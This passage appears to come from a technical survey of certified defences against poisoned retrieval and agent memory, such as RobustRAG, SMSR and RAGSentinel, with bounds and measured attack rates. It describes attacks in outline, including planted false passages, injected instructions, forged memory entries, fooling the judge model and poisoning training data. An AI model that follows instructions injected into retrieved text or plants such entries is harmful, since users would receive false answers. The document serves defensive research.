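Tan and colleagues' abstract reports 71% accuracy with 1% attack success, but in this comparison the full method reached 68%. Accuracy with PRA-RAG was several points higher under attack than without an attack, which suggests that differences of this size are mostly noise. The method did less well on HotpotQA with Mistral, where accuracy under attack was 37%, compared with 56% for keyword aggregation, although the attack succeeded less often (3% against 24%). A later defence, *RAGSentinel* (2026), also looks for geometric consensus among the retrieved documents before passing a trusted selection to the model.

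### Signed entries in an agent's memory

An agent with persistent memory stores notes from its interactions and retrieves them in later sessions, so text that one user plants can affect the answers another receives. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) points out that agents perform better on long tasks when they store and retrieve memories freely, but that this also gives attackers more opportunities.

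Sharma's SMSR (Signed Memory with Smoothed Retrieval) has two parts. The first is a cryptographic signature. When the agent writes an entry, a server computes a code from the text, the session, the time and a secret key, and stores it with the entry. At retrieval, the system ignores entries without a valid code. An attacker who gains access to the database but doesn't have the key has a probability of about 2⁻²⁵⁶ of producing a valid code on each attempt.

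Sharma tested this on a fictional company's assistant, using 15 questions about topics such as expense limits and data retention. Unsigned false entries succeeded 93–100% of the time without a defence and never with the signature defence. But signatures don't stop an attacker who is a legitimate user, because the agent signs whatever it writes after talking to that user.

Sharma also uses an impossibility theorem to argue that signatures are needed. The theorem covers any fixed filter that decides from an entry's content whether to admit it for a given query. Sharma assumes that fluent text exists close to any query in embedding space, and concludes that an attacker can always write a false entry that the filter admits. The theorem is false as stated, because a filter that rejects everything admits no false entries. The proof covers only filters that admit any entry similar enough to the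 query.

A narrower version seems sound. "The approval limit is $10,000" and "the approval limit is $50,000" are equally fluent and relevant, and a filter that sees only the text and has no other knowledge of the policy can't tell which is true, so it has to admit both or reject both. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) tested a filter of this kind, a language model that judged, without any context, whether each retrieved memory seemed trustworthy. With no attack, it withheld at least one memory for 14.9% of questions, and a blind audit of 50 rejected memories found a reason for rejection in the content of only two.

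Even the narrower version doesn't make signatures necessary for a certificate. The vote bound needs only a limit on the number of planted entries, however that limit is enforced. Signatures help enforce it by keeping out anyone who can't write through the agent.

### Five samples and the 10.4% bound

The second part of SMSR deals with attackers who can write signed entries. It uses the vote described earlier, with five random samples of k = 5 entries, each drawn from the d = 20 entries closest to the query. A judge, which is another call to a language model, labels each answer "correct", "malicious" or "neither". The system returns the first answer with the most common label.

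With one planted entry, a sample contains it with probability Δ = 5/20 = 0.25. The proof assumes that every contaminated sample produces the malicious answer and that no clean sample does. The attacker then needs at least three contaminated samples, and because the draws are independent, the probability of this is

10 × 0.25³ × 0.75² + 5 × 0.25⁴ × 0.75 + 0.25⁵ ≈ 0.104.

The terms are the probabilities of exactly three, four and five contaminated samples. Sharma ran 450 trials with 20 honest entries in the store, and the attack succeeded in 8.0% of them. The result was the same for both Claude models used as the agent. In a more realistic test, the attacker only talked to the agent, which then wrote the false entry into its own memory. The attack succeeded 65.3% of the time without the defence and 5.3% with it.

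Other trials used the small store of ten honest entries, where one planted entry raises Δ to 5/11, or 45%. The attacker either repeated one false statement or worded each planted entry differently.

| Candidates | Planted entries | Bound | Measured, same wording | Measured, varied wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 10.4% | 8.0% | not tested |
| 11 | 1 | 41.5% | 37.8% | 43.1% |
| 12 | 2 | 81.2% | 80.0% | 83.1% |
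| 13 | 3 | 94.5% | 92.7% | 96.2% |

The measured rates are close to the bound because the model repeated the planted claim almost every time it saw it. This was close to the worst case in the proof, whereas with pixels the base model classified many contaminated samples correctly. The defence gave almost no protection against three planted entries in the small store.

A-MemGuard, a defence without a certificate, did better than SMSR in one comparison. The version that Sharma tested answers once with the memory and once without it, and uses the answer without memory if the two disagree. In the store with 20 honest entries, the attack succeeded against A-MemGuard in 3.8% of 450 trials, less than half the rate for SMSR. A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance, although Sharma calls the two comparable. But a model without memory doesn't know a company's internal rules, so A-MemGuard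 would probably also reject many honest entries.

### How a consistent minority wins

Suppose two of five samples are contaminated and both produce "The limit is $50,000". The other three produce differently worded versions of "I don't know". If votes are counted by exact wording, the false answer gets two votes and each of the others gets one, so the false answer wins with a minority of the samples. Sharma calls this the consistent minority effect.

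Under such a vote, the attacker may need only two contaminated samples instead of three. That would raise the probability of getting enough of them from 10.4% to 37% with 20 candidates, and from 41.5% to 75% with eleven. In one run of the 15 questions with the small store, the attack succeeded 93.3% of the time when Sharma counted exact strings, but 13.3% when counting the judge's labels for the same answers. The 13.3% was partly luck, since the rate over 450 trials was 37.8%.

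Counting labels doesn't fully solve the problem, because the clean samples can still split between "correct" and "neither". With seven samples, three malicious labels beat two "correct" and two "neither", although three is not a majority. With five samples, the result can be a 2–2–1 tie, and the algorithm has no stated rule for breaking ties. The proof omits these cases because it counts only those in which at least half of the samples are contaminated. If the attacker won every such case, the bound for one planted entry among 20 would be 24.4% instead of 7.1% for seven samples, and 36.7% instead of 10.4% for five.

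This may be why all three measured rates for varied wording are slightly above the bound, although each excess is small enough to be sampling error. An easy fix is for the system to return an answer only when more than half of all samples support it, and otherwise abstain, which makes the original calculation correct.

The labels are harder to replace. The judge needs the real limit to label "The limit is $50,000" as malicious. An evaluation can supply it, but a deployed system that already had the right answer would not need a vote. The algorithm would also return an answer it had labelled malicious if that label were the most common. A real deployment would have to group answers by meaning without knowing which group is right, and the attacker might manipulate that step too.

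The bound also covers only the false answer the attacker wants. Like the validity guarantee that Ghitu and Wicker derived for generated text, it allows the attack to change the answer in other ways. In Sharma's illustration of the label count, the winner is "neither", so the attack fails but the employee still doesn't learn the limit. Sharma reports the rate of correct answers only for queries without an attack, where it fell from 90% to 85%. If the 80 such trials were divided equally among the four configurations, that difference is one question.

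### When more samples help

As the number of samples grows, the contaminated share approaches Δ. More samples therefore reduce the attacker's chances if Δ is below one half and increase them if it is above. The bounds for 20 candidates and k = 5 are as follows.

| Samples per query | One planted entry (Δ = 25%) | Two planted entries (Δ = 44.7%) | Three planted entries (Δ = 60.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
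| 5 | 10.4% | 40.2% | 68.4% |
| 11 | 3.4% | 36.0% | 75.5% |
| 101 | under 0.001% | about 14% | about 98% |

The threshold is the same as for the exact vote, whose largest radius for this list is 2. Near that threshold, more samples reduce the risk only slowly, and with two planted entries even 101 samples leave a considerable risk.

A larger pool of candidates lowers Δ. Sharma's rule of thumb for five samples of five entries is that about 19 candidates for each planted entry keep the bound near 10%. Sharma also says that with five or more planted entries, the bound stays near 100% however large the pool is, but this is inconsistent with the formula. With 100 candidates and five planted entries, a sample has a 23% chance of including at least one planted entry, and the bound is 8.4%.

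The drawback of a large pool is that it dilutes honest entries as much as planted ones. If only five honest entries among the 100 answer the question, at least one of them also appears in only 23% of the samples. Most samples then contain nothing useful, so the likely result is no answer.

Sharma suggests keeping the number of planted entries low by limiting how much each user can write and rejecting near-copies of existing entries. Sharma also argues that RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG can't protect a memory that keeps growing, since they assume a fixed collection and a known limit on planted passages. But the certificates of these two defences cover only the list retrieved for one query, however the collection grows, and SMSR also needs a limit on the planted entries in that list.

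### Risk that accumulates over queries

A certificate from an exact vote applies to the answer itself. If the system runs all 15,504 subsets of five from 20 entries and the winning answer has a large enough lead, one planted entry can't change the result, however often users ask the question. This again requires repeatable answers. Bhowmik found that the accuracy of an agent on a commercial model varied by up to 3.0 percentage points between identical runs, even with random token choice turned off. An operator may therefore need more control over the model than a commercial service allows.

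SMSR draws new samples for every query, so its 10.4% risk applies to each query separately. If ten employees ask about the expense limit, the probability that at least one receives the false answer can be as high as 1 − 0.896¹⁰, or about 67%. After 50 queries, it can exceed 99%. The planted entry stays in memory, so the attacker doesn't have to do anything further.

Whether this is acceptable depends on how much harm one wrong answer can do. A false holiday allowance is easy to correct, but a false approval limit may lead to a payment the company can't recover. Taking 21 samples would lower the bound to 0.6% per query, or about 6% over ten queries.

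Each sample takes two model calls, one for the answer and one for the judge, so a query needs ten calls with five samples and 42 with 21. The four simpler memory defences that Bhowmik measured have no certificates, but running them all together without any attack added at most 4.5% to the number of tokens, with no detectable loss of accuracy.

An operator could also stop the risk from growing when a question is repeated by deriving the samples from the question and a secret key, so the same question always gets the same samples. If those samples led to the false answer, the question would return it every time, and each new wording would get new samples and therefore another chance of the false answer.

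## How adaptive attackers test the retrieval certificates

On MNIST, random ablation certifies a median of 8 altered pixels, while the published attack on it needed 31. Retrieval certificates show a similar gap between what is proven and what attacks have achieved. RobustRAG, using Mistral-7B and keyword aggregation, has a certified accuracy of 38% on open RealtimeQA questions when one passage in ten is planted, but it answered 72% correctly when Xiang and colleagues attacked it. An adaptive attacker may be able to push accuracy below 72%, towards the certified 38%, or may violate one of the proof's assumptions.

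### Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack

Xiang and colleagues tried two attacks, each with one planted passage in ten. In the first, the passage contained an instruction to give a particular false answer. In the second, it contained a false text in the style of PoisonedRAG, written by GPT-4 to support that answer. Both passages repeated their content ten times to strengthen the attack.

| Model and rule | Questions | No attack | Planted instruction | Planted false text | Certified |
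|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, keywords | RealtimeQA | 71% | 72% | 72% | 38% |
| Mistral-7B, keywords | Natural Questions | 61% | 62% | 64% | 26% |
| Mistral-7B, decoding | RealtimeQA | 62% | 57% | 56% | 37% |
| Mistral-7B, decoding | Natural Questions | 62% | 65% | 63% | 29% |
| Llama-2-7B, keywords | RealtimeQA | 64% | 64% | 64% | 34% |
| Llama-2-7B, keywords | Natural Questions | 56% | 55% | 55% | 31% |
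| Llama-2-7B, decoding | RealtimeQA | 61% | 59% | 60% | 31% |
| Llama-2-7B, decoding | Natural Questions | 53% | 51% | 51% | 36% |
| GPT-3.5, keywords | RealtimeQA | 56.4% | 52.6% | 51.6% | 37.8% |
| GPT-3.5, keywords | Natural Questions | 54.2% | 53.0% | 52.6% | 37.0% |

Neither attack lowered RobustRAG's accuracy by more than six points. In an ordinary RAG system, Mistral's accuracy on RealtimeQA fell from 69% to 5% with the planted instruction and to 16% with the false text.

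These results are little help in judging how loose the certificates are. In the first row, the share of questions that the system would answer correctly under every possible attack is between 38% and 71%. The two attacks don't narrow that range, because accuracy was no lower under attack than without one.

The attacks were also poorly suited to the defence, because each promoted a false answer chosen in advance, whatever the honest passages contained. Under keyword aggregation with the default thresholds, a word that appears in no honest answer can't reach the last prompt if six or more passages produce an answer, even if one passage repeats it. For many questions, then, the attacks could not get their false answer into the last prompt. The proof also covers an attacker who promotes a wrong answer that an honest page already mentions, but nobody tested that attacker here.

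The chosen false answer still appeared in 11–15% of Mistral's replies. Since accuracy didn't fall, it must have appeared mostly in replies that were wrong anyway, or next to the right answer. Some of these cases may be questions where five or fewer passages produced an answer, since a single copy of a word is then enough.

### An attack aimed at the aggregation rule

To measure the slack, a tester would start with the questions that the system answers correctly but can't certify. Mistral with keywords has 33 of these among the 100 RealtimeQA questions. Knowing the honest passages, the model and the counting rule, the tester would search for a passage that makes the final answer to each question wrong in any way. Each success would show that the system was right not to certify that question. The other questions would remain undecided, since a better search might succeed.

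The certification procedure can direct this search. When it does not issue a certificate, it has often found a set of keywords that leads to a wrong final answer. The proof assumes that a planted passage can make the model produce any combination of the undecided keywords the attacker wants. A real model, answering briefly from one passage, may not produce that combination, and the test would measure how often it does. Questions with more than 15 undecided keywords need separate treatment, because the procedure stops without finding any wrong answer.

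The certificate for a plain vote has much less room to be loose. On multiple-choice questions, Mistral was 81% accurate and had a certified accuracy of 71%, so its accuracy under attack can exceed the certified figure by at most ten points. If a question has no certificate, the runner-up is within one vote of the leader among the nine honest passages, and a planted passage that makes the model pick the runner-up will force a tie or win outright. Sharma's memory experiments, where the measured attack rate of 8.0% was close to the bound of 10.4%, suggest that such attacks usually work. Most of the looseness in RobustRAG therefore probably comes from the rules for combining free text, not from isolation.

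Tests published in 2025 and 2026 seem to stop short of this experiment. In *Logic Hijacking of RAG*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replayed five single-text attacks against a defence modelled on RobustRAG, using Llama-3.1-8B and five passages per question. The attacks succeeded 12–48% of the time across three benchmarks. The defence cut the success rate of their own attack from 82% to 43% on Natural Questions and from 40% to 20% on MS MARCO. A one-text version of PoisonedRAG rose from 14% to 18% on MS MARCO, so isolation gave no visible protection there.

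None of these texts was adapted to the aggregation rule, and the results don't contradict any certificate. One planted passage in five is a stronger attack than one in ten. If the defence used RobustRAG's default thresholds, a keyword would need to appear in only one of five answers (0.2 × 5 = 1), so the planted passage could put any word into the final prompt and the defence couldn't certify anything.

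The comparison in *RAGSentinel* used only one planted passage in ten. Across three attacks, three benchmarks and three language models, RobustRAG's accuracy never fell by more than six points, but on HotpotQA the attacker's answer still appeared in 19–40% of replies. Xiang and colleagues found the same pattern with older models, also using attacks that weren't adapted to the aggregation rule.

### More planted texts than the list allows

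The theorem limits the number of planted passages on the retrieved list, which may differ greatly from the number in the collection. Zhao and colleagues added one text per question to collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million passages, and it reached the top five for 97–100% of the targeted questions. When they added 100 planted texts at once and asked 100 unrelated questions, none of the texts reached the top five. However, an attacker who aimed all 100 texts at a single question could fill the whole list.

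An operator can't derive ρ from the share of the collection an attacker might control. In PoisonedRAG, the attacker's five texts per question made up about two millionths of the collection but nearly everything the model read.

*GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured attack success against RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG when three or five of the ten passages in the list are planted. The table gives the results for HotpotQA, Natural Questions and MS MARCO, in that order.

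| Model and defence | Three planted in ten | Five planted in ten |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no defence | 32% / 22% / 22% | 30% / 40% / 23% |
| GPT-4o, RobustRAG | 30% / 24% / 27% | 33% / 30% / 37% |
| GPT-4o, ReliabilityRAG | 16% / 14% / 20% | 46% / 37% / 40% |
| Llama-2-13B, no defence | 74% / 68% / 72% | 77% / 80% / 87% |
| Llama-2-13B, RobustRAG | 33% / 30% / 20% | 62% / 76% / 72% |
| Llama-2-13B, ReliabilityRAG | 18% / 14% / 12% | 48% / 30% / 42% |

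With three planted passages, both defences still helped Llama-2 a good deal, although RobustRAG's default thresholds can't certify anything against three and ReliabilityRAG's theorem for an imperfect detector allows only two. With five, RobustRAG lost most of its benefit for Llama-2, but ReliabilityRAG still lowered attack success by 29 to 50 points. On two of the three benchmarks, attacks on GPT-4o with five planted passages succeeded more often with ReliabilityRAG than with no defence. RobustRAG did little for GPT-4o with either three or five, perhaps because that model already resists many planted texts when it can compare all ten passages, and handling each passage separately prevents the comparison.

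Kim, Lee and Koo (2025), in *Rescuing the Unpoisoned*, went further and used four planted passages for every clean one. In this setting, attacks on Google's Gemini succeeded 89% of the time without a defence and 69% of the time with RobustRAG. No rule that gives every passage equal weight could do well here, because most of the passages are planted.

A longer list helps only if the additional passages are useful and the attacker doesn't plant more texts in response. An operator could also treat all passages from one website or account as a single unit, so that ρ limits the number of websites or accounts. Adding pages to the same site would then no longer help the attacker, but creating more accounts still could.

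### Keeping planted texts off the list

Xiang and colleagues do not defend the retrieval stage, and they recommend reducing the number of planted passages before RobustRAG receives the list. Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025) propose two ways to do this in *RAGPart & RAGMask*. They also object to isolation, because it needs many clean passages that each answer the question alone, and a separate language model call for each passage. Both of their defences run only the retriever, which is a much smaller model.

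RAGPart applies a form of ablation inside each document. It cuts the document into N fragments, computes a vector for each, and averages the vectors of k fragments at a time. Each combination of fragments places the document at a slightly different point in the search space and produces its own list of results. RAGPart then returns the documents that appear on the most lists. The method relies on two effects: fragments of an ordinary document tend to have vectors similar to that of the whole, and averaging reduces the influence of a short passage inserted to make the retriever select the document.

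RAGMask hides one short stretch of a document at a time and recomputes how well the document matches the question. If hiding a stretch makes the match much worse, RAGMask deletes that stretch as suspicious. It then ranks the documents again.

Pathmanathan and colleagues tested both defences with four retrievers and four kinds of attack on Natural Questions and the financial benchmark FIQA. For each of 512 questions, the attacker added text to three randomly chosen, irrelevant documents to try to get them retrieved. Both defences consistently reduced the share of questions for which at least one of these documents was retrieved, and mostly preserved the retrieval of relevant documents. A filter that looks for unnatural text could detect meaningless strings of tokens but not readable insertions.

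RAGPart lacks the guarantee of the partition defences that inspired it. Those defences take a vote with a single winner, which a minority of corrupted parts can't change. But a retriever returns several documents, and a planted one can get onto the final list without ranking first in any combination, as long as it appears on enough of the lists. Pathmanathan and colleagues point out that returning only one document would restore the guarantee but make RAGPart much less useful.

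A more basic difficulty is that the vote over fragments assumes the attacker controls only a minority of them. That is reasonable when the attacker inserts text into an irrelevant document, but an attacker who writes the whole document controls every fragment and can make them all about the question. In the PoisonedRAG experiments, the false passage succeeded 69% of the time even without the copied question that attracts the retriever, so deleting suspicious stretches of text would leave a serious attack in place.

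Success is also measured by how often at least one planted document gets through, whereas RobustRAG's certificate requires a limit on how many do. Neither method proves such a limit, so an operator can use them to make ρ = 1 more plausible but can't include them in the proof.

### Questions with few honest sources

Certified accuracy is an average over a test set, so even a high value gives no guarantee on the uncertified questions, which an attacker can choose to target. For Mistral with keywords, 33 of the 71 correctly answered RealtimeQA questions had no certificate, and on Natural Questions 35 of 61 had none. On multiple-choice questions, only 10 of 81 correct answers lacked one.

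Anyone can find these questions by running a search and checking whether only one page gives the answer. If only one genuine passage answers a question, one planted passage can force a tie, so the certified radius is zero before the attacker writes anything. Liu and colleagues tested AI search on the extreme case, a concept they had invented and that no genuine page mentioned. Xiang and colleagues don't try to protect such questions.

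The system can use the live margin check to recognise a narrow vote and abstain. The user then gets no answer instead of a possibly false one, which may be acceptable for a search assistant but lets an attacker block answers to obscure questions. Retrieving more passages helps if more good sources exist. A company's expense limit may appear in only one document, so requiring independent sources makes little sense there, and controlling who can edit that document matters more than any vote.

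### Deceiving the judge

Counting open answers faithfully often requires a second model to decide which ones agree, and the attacker's text can influence that model too.

Shen and colleagues tested an injected instruction designed to evade ReliabilityRAG's contradiction detector. When the planted document ranked near the top, it entered the final set more often than the ordinary attack did, but did less harm when it got in. It was also weaker than the ordinary attack against an ordinary RAG system, presumably because a text that avoids openly contradicting the honest pages is less able to overturn their answer. This is one adaptive attack by the designers of the defence, and designers' attacks on their own defences have often turned out to be too weak.

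Even when the detector fails on planted documents, the attacker can remove only a limited number of honest ones. Suppose the list contains eight honest documents and two planted ones. The detector correctly finds no conflicts among the honest documents, but the planted texts fool it completely. The eight honest documents form a consistent set, so the largest such set has at least eight members. At most two of those can be planted, so at least six honest documents remain and the attacker has removed at most two. However, the two planted documents may still reach the final prompt, where the model reads everything together and no proof applies.

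Sharma checked the judge in SMSR by comparing the labels that two Claude models gave to 84 answers. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.955, where 1 is perfect. The labels were consistent on those answers, but this doesn't show how either model would label an answer written to mislead it, and two models from the same company may share a weakness.

Using models from different companies doesn't protect against poisoning if they all read the same poisoned text. In *TriShieldRAG*, Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three such models answer from the same passages and compared their answers. In some tests the models agreed 96% of the time while the attack succeeded in nearly 99% of cases. Mohanty and colleagues conclude that independence comes from isolating the passages, as RobustRAG does, rather than from varying the models.

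The safest defence is to keep the attacker's sentences away from the component that does the counting. Keyword aggregation comes close, because a fixed program counts the words and the final prompt contains only those that pass the threshold. However, this method loses any information that a list of words can't convey.

### Predictable samples and poisoned models

In SMSR's main setting, each of the 20 entries has a 10.4% chance of appearing in at least three of the five samples, so on average about two of the 20 positions appear in a majority of the samples. The 10.4% bound assumes that the attacker can't foresee the draw. An attacker who knows the samples in advance and can influence where a planted entry ranks could aim for one of those positions, and the bound would no longer hold.

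In *Machine Learning Needs Better Randomness Standards*, Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023) demonstrated a related attack on Gaussian smoothing. By tampering with the random number generator, they made the certification procedure misstate a model's robustness by a factor of up to 81. Standard statistical tests of randomness didn't detect the small changes they made. The same concern applies to any certificate that relies on sampling.

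A system can avoid the problem by drawing fresh samples from a secure random number generator after the list is fixed. It can also avoid sampling altogether, for example by using RobustRAG or by taking a vote over all 45 pairs from ten passages.

An attacker who poisons the base model's training data can instead shrink the certified radius without invalidating the proof. In *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?*, Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2021) altered training images almost invisibly and reduced the average certified radius of a chosen class by more than 30%, even when the victim used training methods meant to enlarge it. The radius fell because the poisoned model was less stable under noise, but the proof still held because randomised smoothing certifies whatever model it is applied to.

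In retrieval, a poisoned model could receive valid certificates for false answers, which is worse than losing its certificates. The vote bound guarantees that planted passages can't change the answer, but a model that has learned a false answer may give it for every clean passage, so the false answer gets a large majority and is certified. Isolating the passages also doesn't help if training has taught the model to react to a phrase in the question, because the question is part of every prompt. A panel of different models would be useful against a poisoned model, provided that each one still reads the passages separately to protect against poisoned passages.

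### Premises about counts and premises about content

The premise "at most one of the ten passages is planted" limits only the number of planted passages. A planted passage can be fluent, persuasive or full of hidden instructions without making the premise false. To violate it, an attacker has to get a second planted passage onto the list, and wording matters for that only because it affects what the retriever returns.

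Other defences rely on assumptions about what planted texts are like. Tan and colleagues, for example, design PRA-RAG mainly for planted false texts, not injected instructions. Sharma distinguishes SMSR's count-based certificate from such defences. For comparison, Sharma built three content filters (a list of banned words, a measure of unusual text and a detector of outliers in meaning). False entries written as ordinary company policy evaded all three every time.

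An attacker who writes the content can usually find out what a filter detects. Against the original PoisonedRAG texts, the three layers of TriShieldRAG reduced attack success on Natural Questions from 79% to 1%. Mohanty and colleagues then changed only the formatting of the planted documents. All 500 they tested passed the first layer, and the attack succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 56% for a system with no defence. The later layers depended on planted passages being a minority of those retrieved. The researchers had derived that a planted share of up to 50% would be safe, but they measured limits of 21% on Natural Questions and 25% and 56% on two other collections. These layers process the passages together, so a simple majority of genuine ones wasn't enough to protect the answer.

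GuardRAG relies on planted texts tending to resemble one another. It groups the retrieved passages by meaning and deletes the most suspicious group of three or more. In 896 of 900 cases, planted passages were closer to each other than to genuine ones. Deleting the group reduced attack success on HotpotQA from 76% to 6%, even when the attacker split five texts into two different groups. When the attacker could use feedback from the defence to choose less similar texts, attack success was 23%. Unlike any method based on counting, GuardRAG may work when planted passages are the majority. But a single planted passage can't form a suspicious group, which is the case RobustRAG handles best.

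RAGSentinel combines both kinds of premise in one theorem. It runs the question through a separate language encoder, first alone and then with each passage, and records how each passage shifts the encoder's internal state. It subtracts the average shift of all the passages, finds the centre of what remains, and keeps the half of the list nearest to the consensus. The theorem guarantees that this half contains no planted passage if three assumptions hold:

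- Fewer than half of the passages are planted.
- The honest passages have similar remaining shifts, with an average clearly different from zero.
- The shift of every planted passage points in a clearly different direction from that of every honest one.

The first assumption is about a count, and the other two are about content. The theorem's conditions show how restrictive the assumptions about content are. Let D be the largest distance between the shifts of any two honest passages. For a list of d passages, the average honest shift must be longer than D · d/(d − 2ρ), which is 1.25 · D with one planted passage in ten. In that case, because the ten remaining shifts add up to zero, the distance between the planted shift and the average honest shift is ten times the latter's length. The theorem therefore applies only if that distance is more than 12.5 · D.

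Ordinary search results seem unlikely to meet this condition because some are irrelevant, and the operator can't check it without knowing which passages are poisoned. An attacker can make the condition fail by writing a passage whose effect on the encoder isn't extreme.

RAGSentinel worked well as a practical filter. When one passage in ten was planted, attacks succeeded 3–11% of the time across all the models and benchmarks, and three adaptive attacks raised the rate on HotpotQA from about 8% to at most 11%. The adaptive attackers knew the procedure but couldn't query the encoder. The default encoder, BGE-M3, is publicly available, so a real attacker could guess it and practise on a copy. *RAGSentinel* lists attackers' direct access to the encoder as an open problem.

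An operator can use a content filter without giving up a count certificate if the filter judges each passage separately. A planted text then can't affect which honest passages the filter keeps, so the filtered lists with and without the attack still differ by at most ρ passages. A vote over isolated passages keeps its guarantee even if the filter misses every planted text. GuardRAG and RAGSentinel compare each passage with the rest of the list, so a planted text can influence which honest passages they remove. Such filters can also remove honest passages when there is no attacker. When Jiao and colleagues added paraphrases of correct passages to clean lists, GuardRAG deleted an average of 3.56 passages per question as a suspicious group, and accuracy fell from 90% to 72%.
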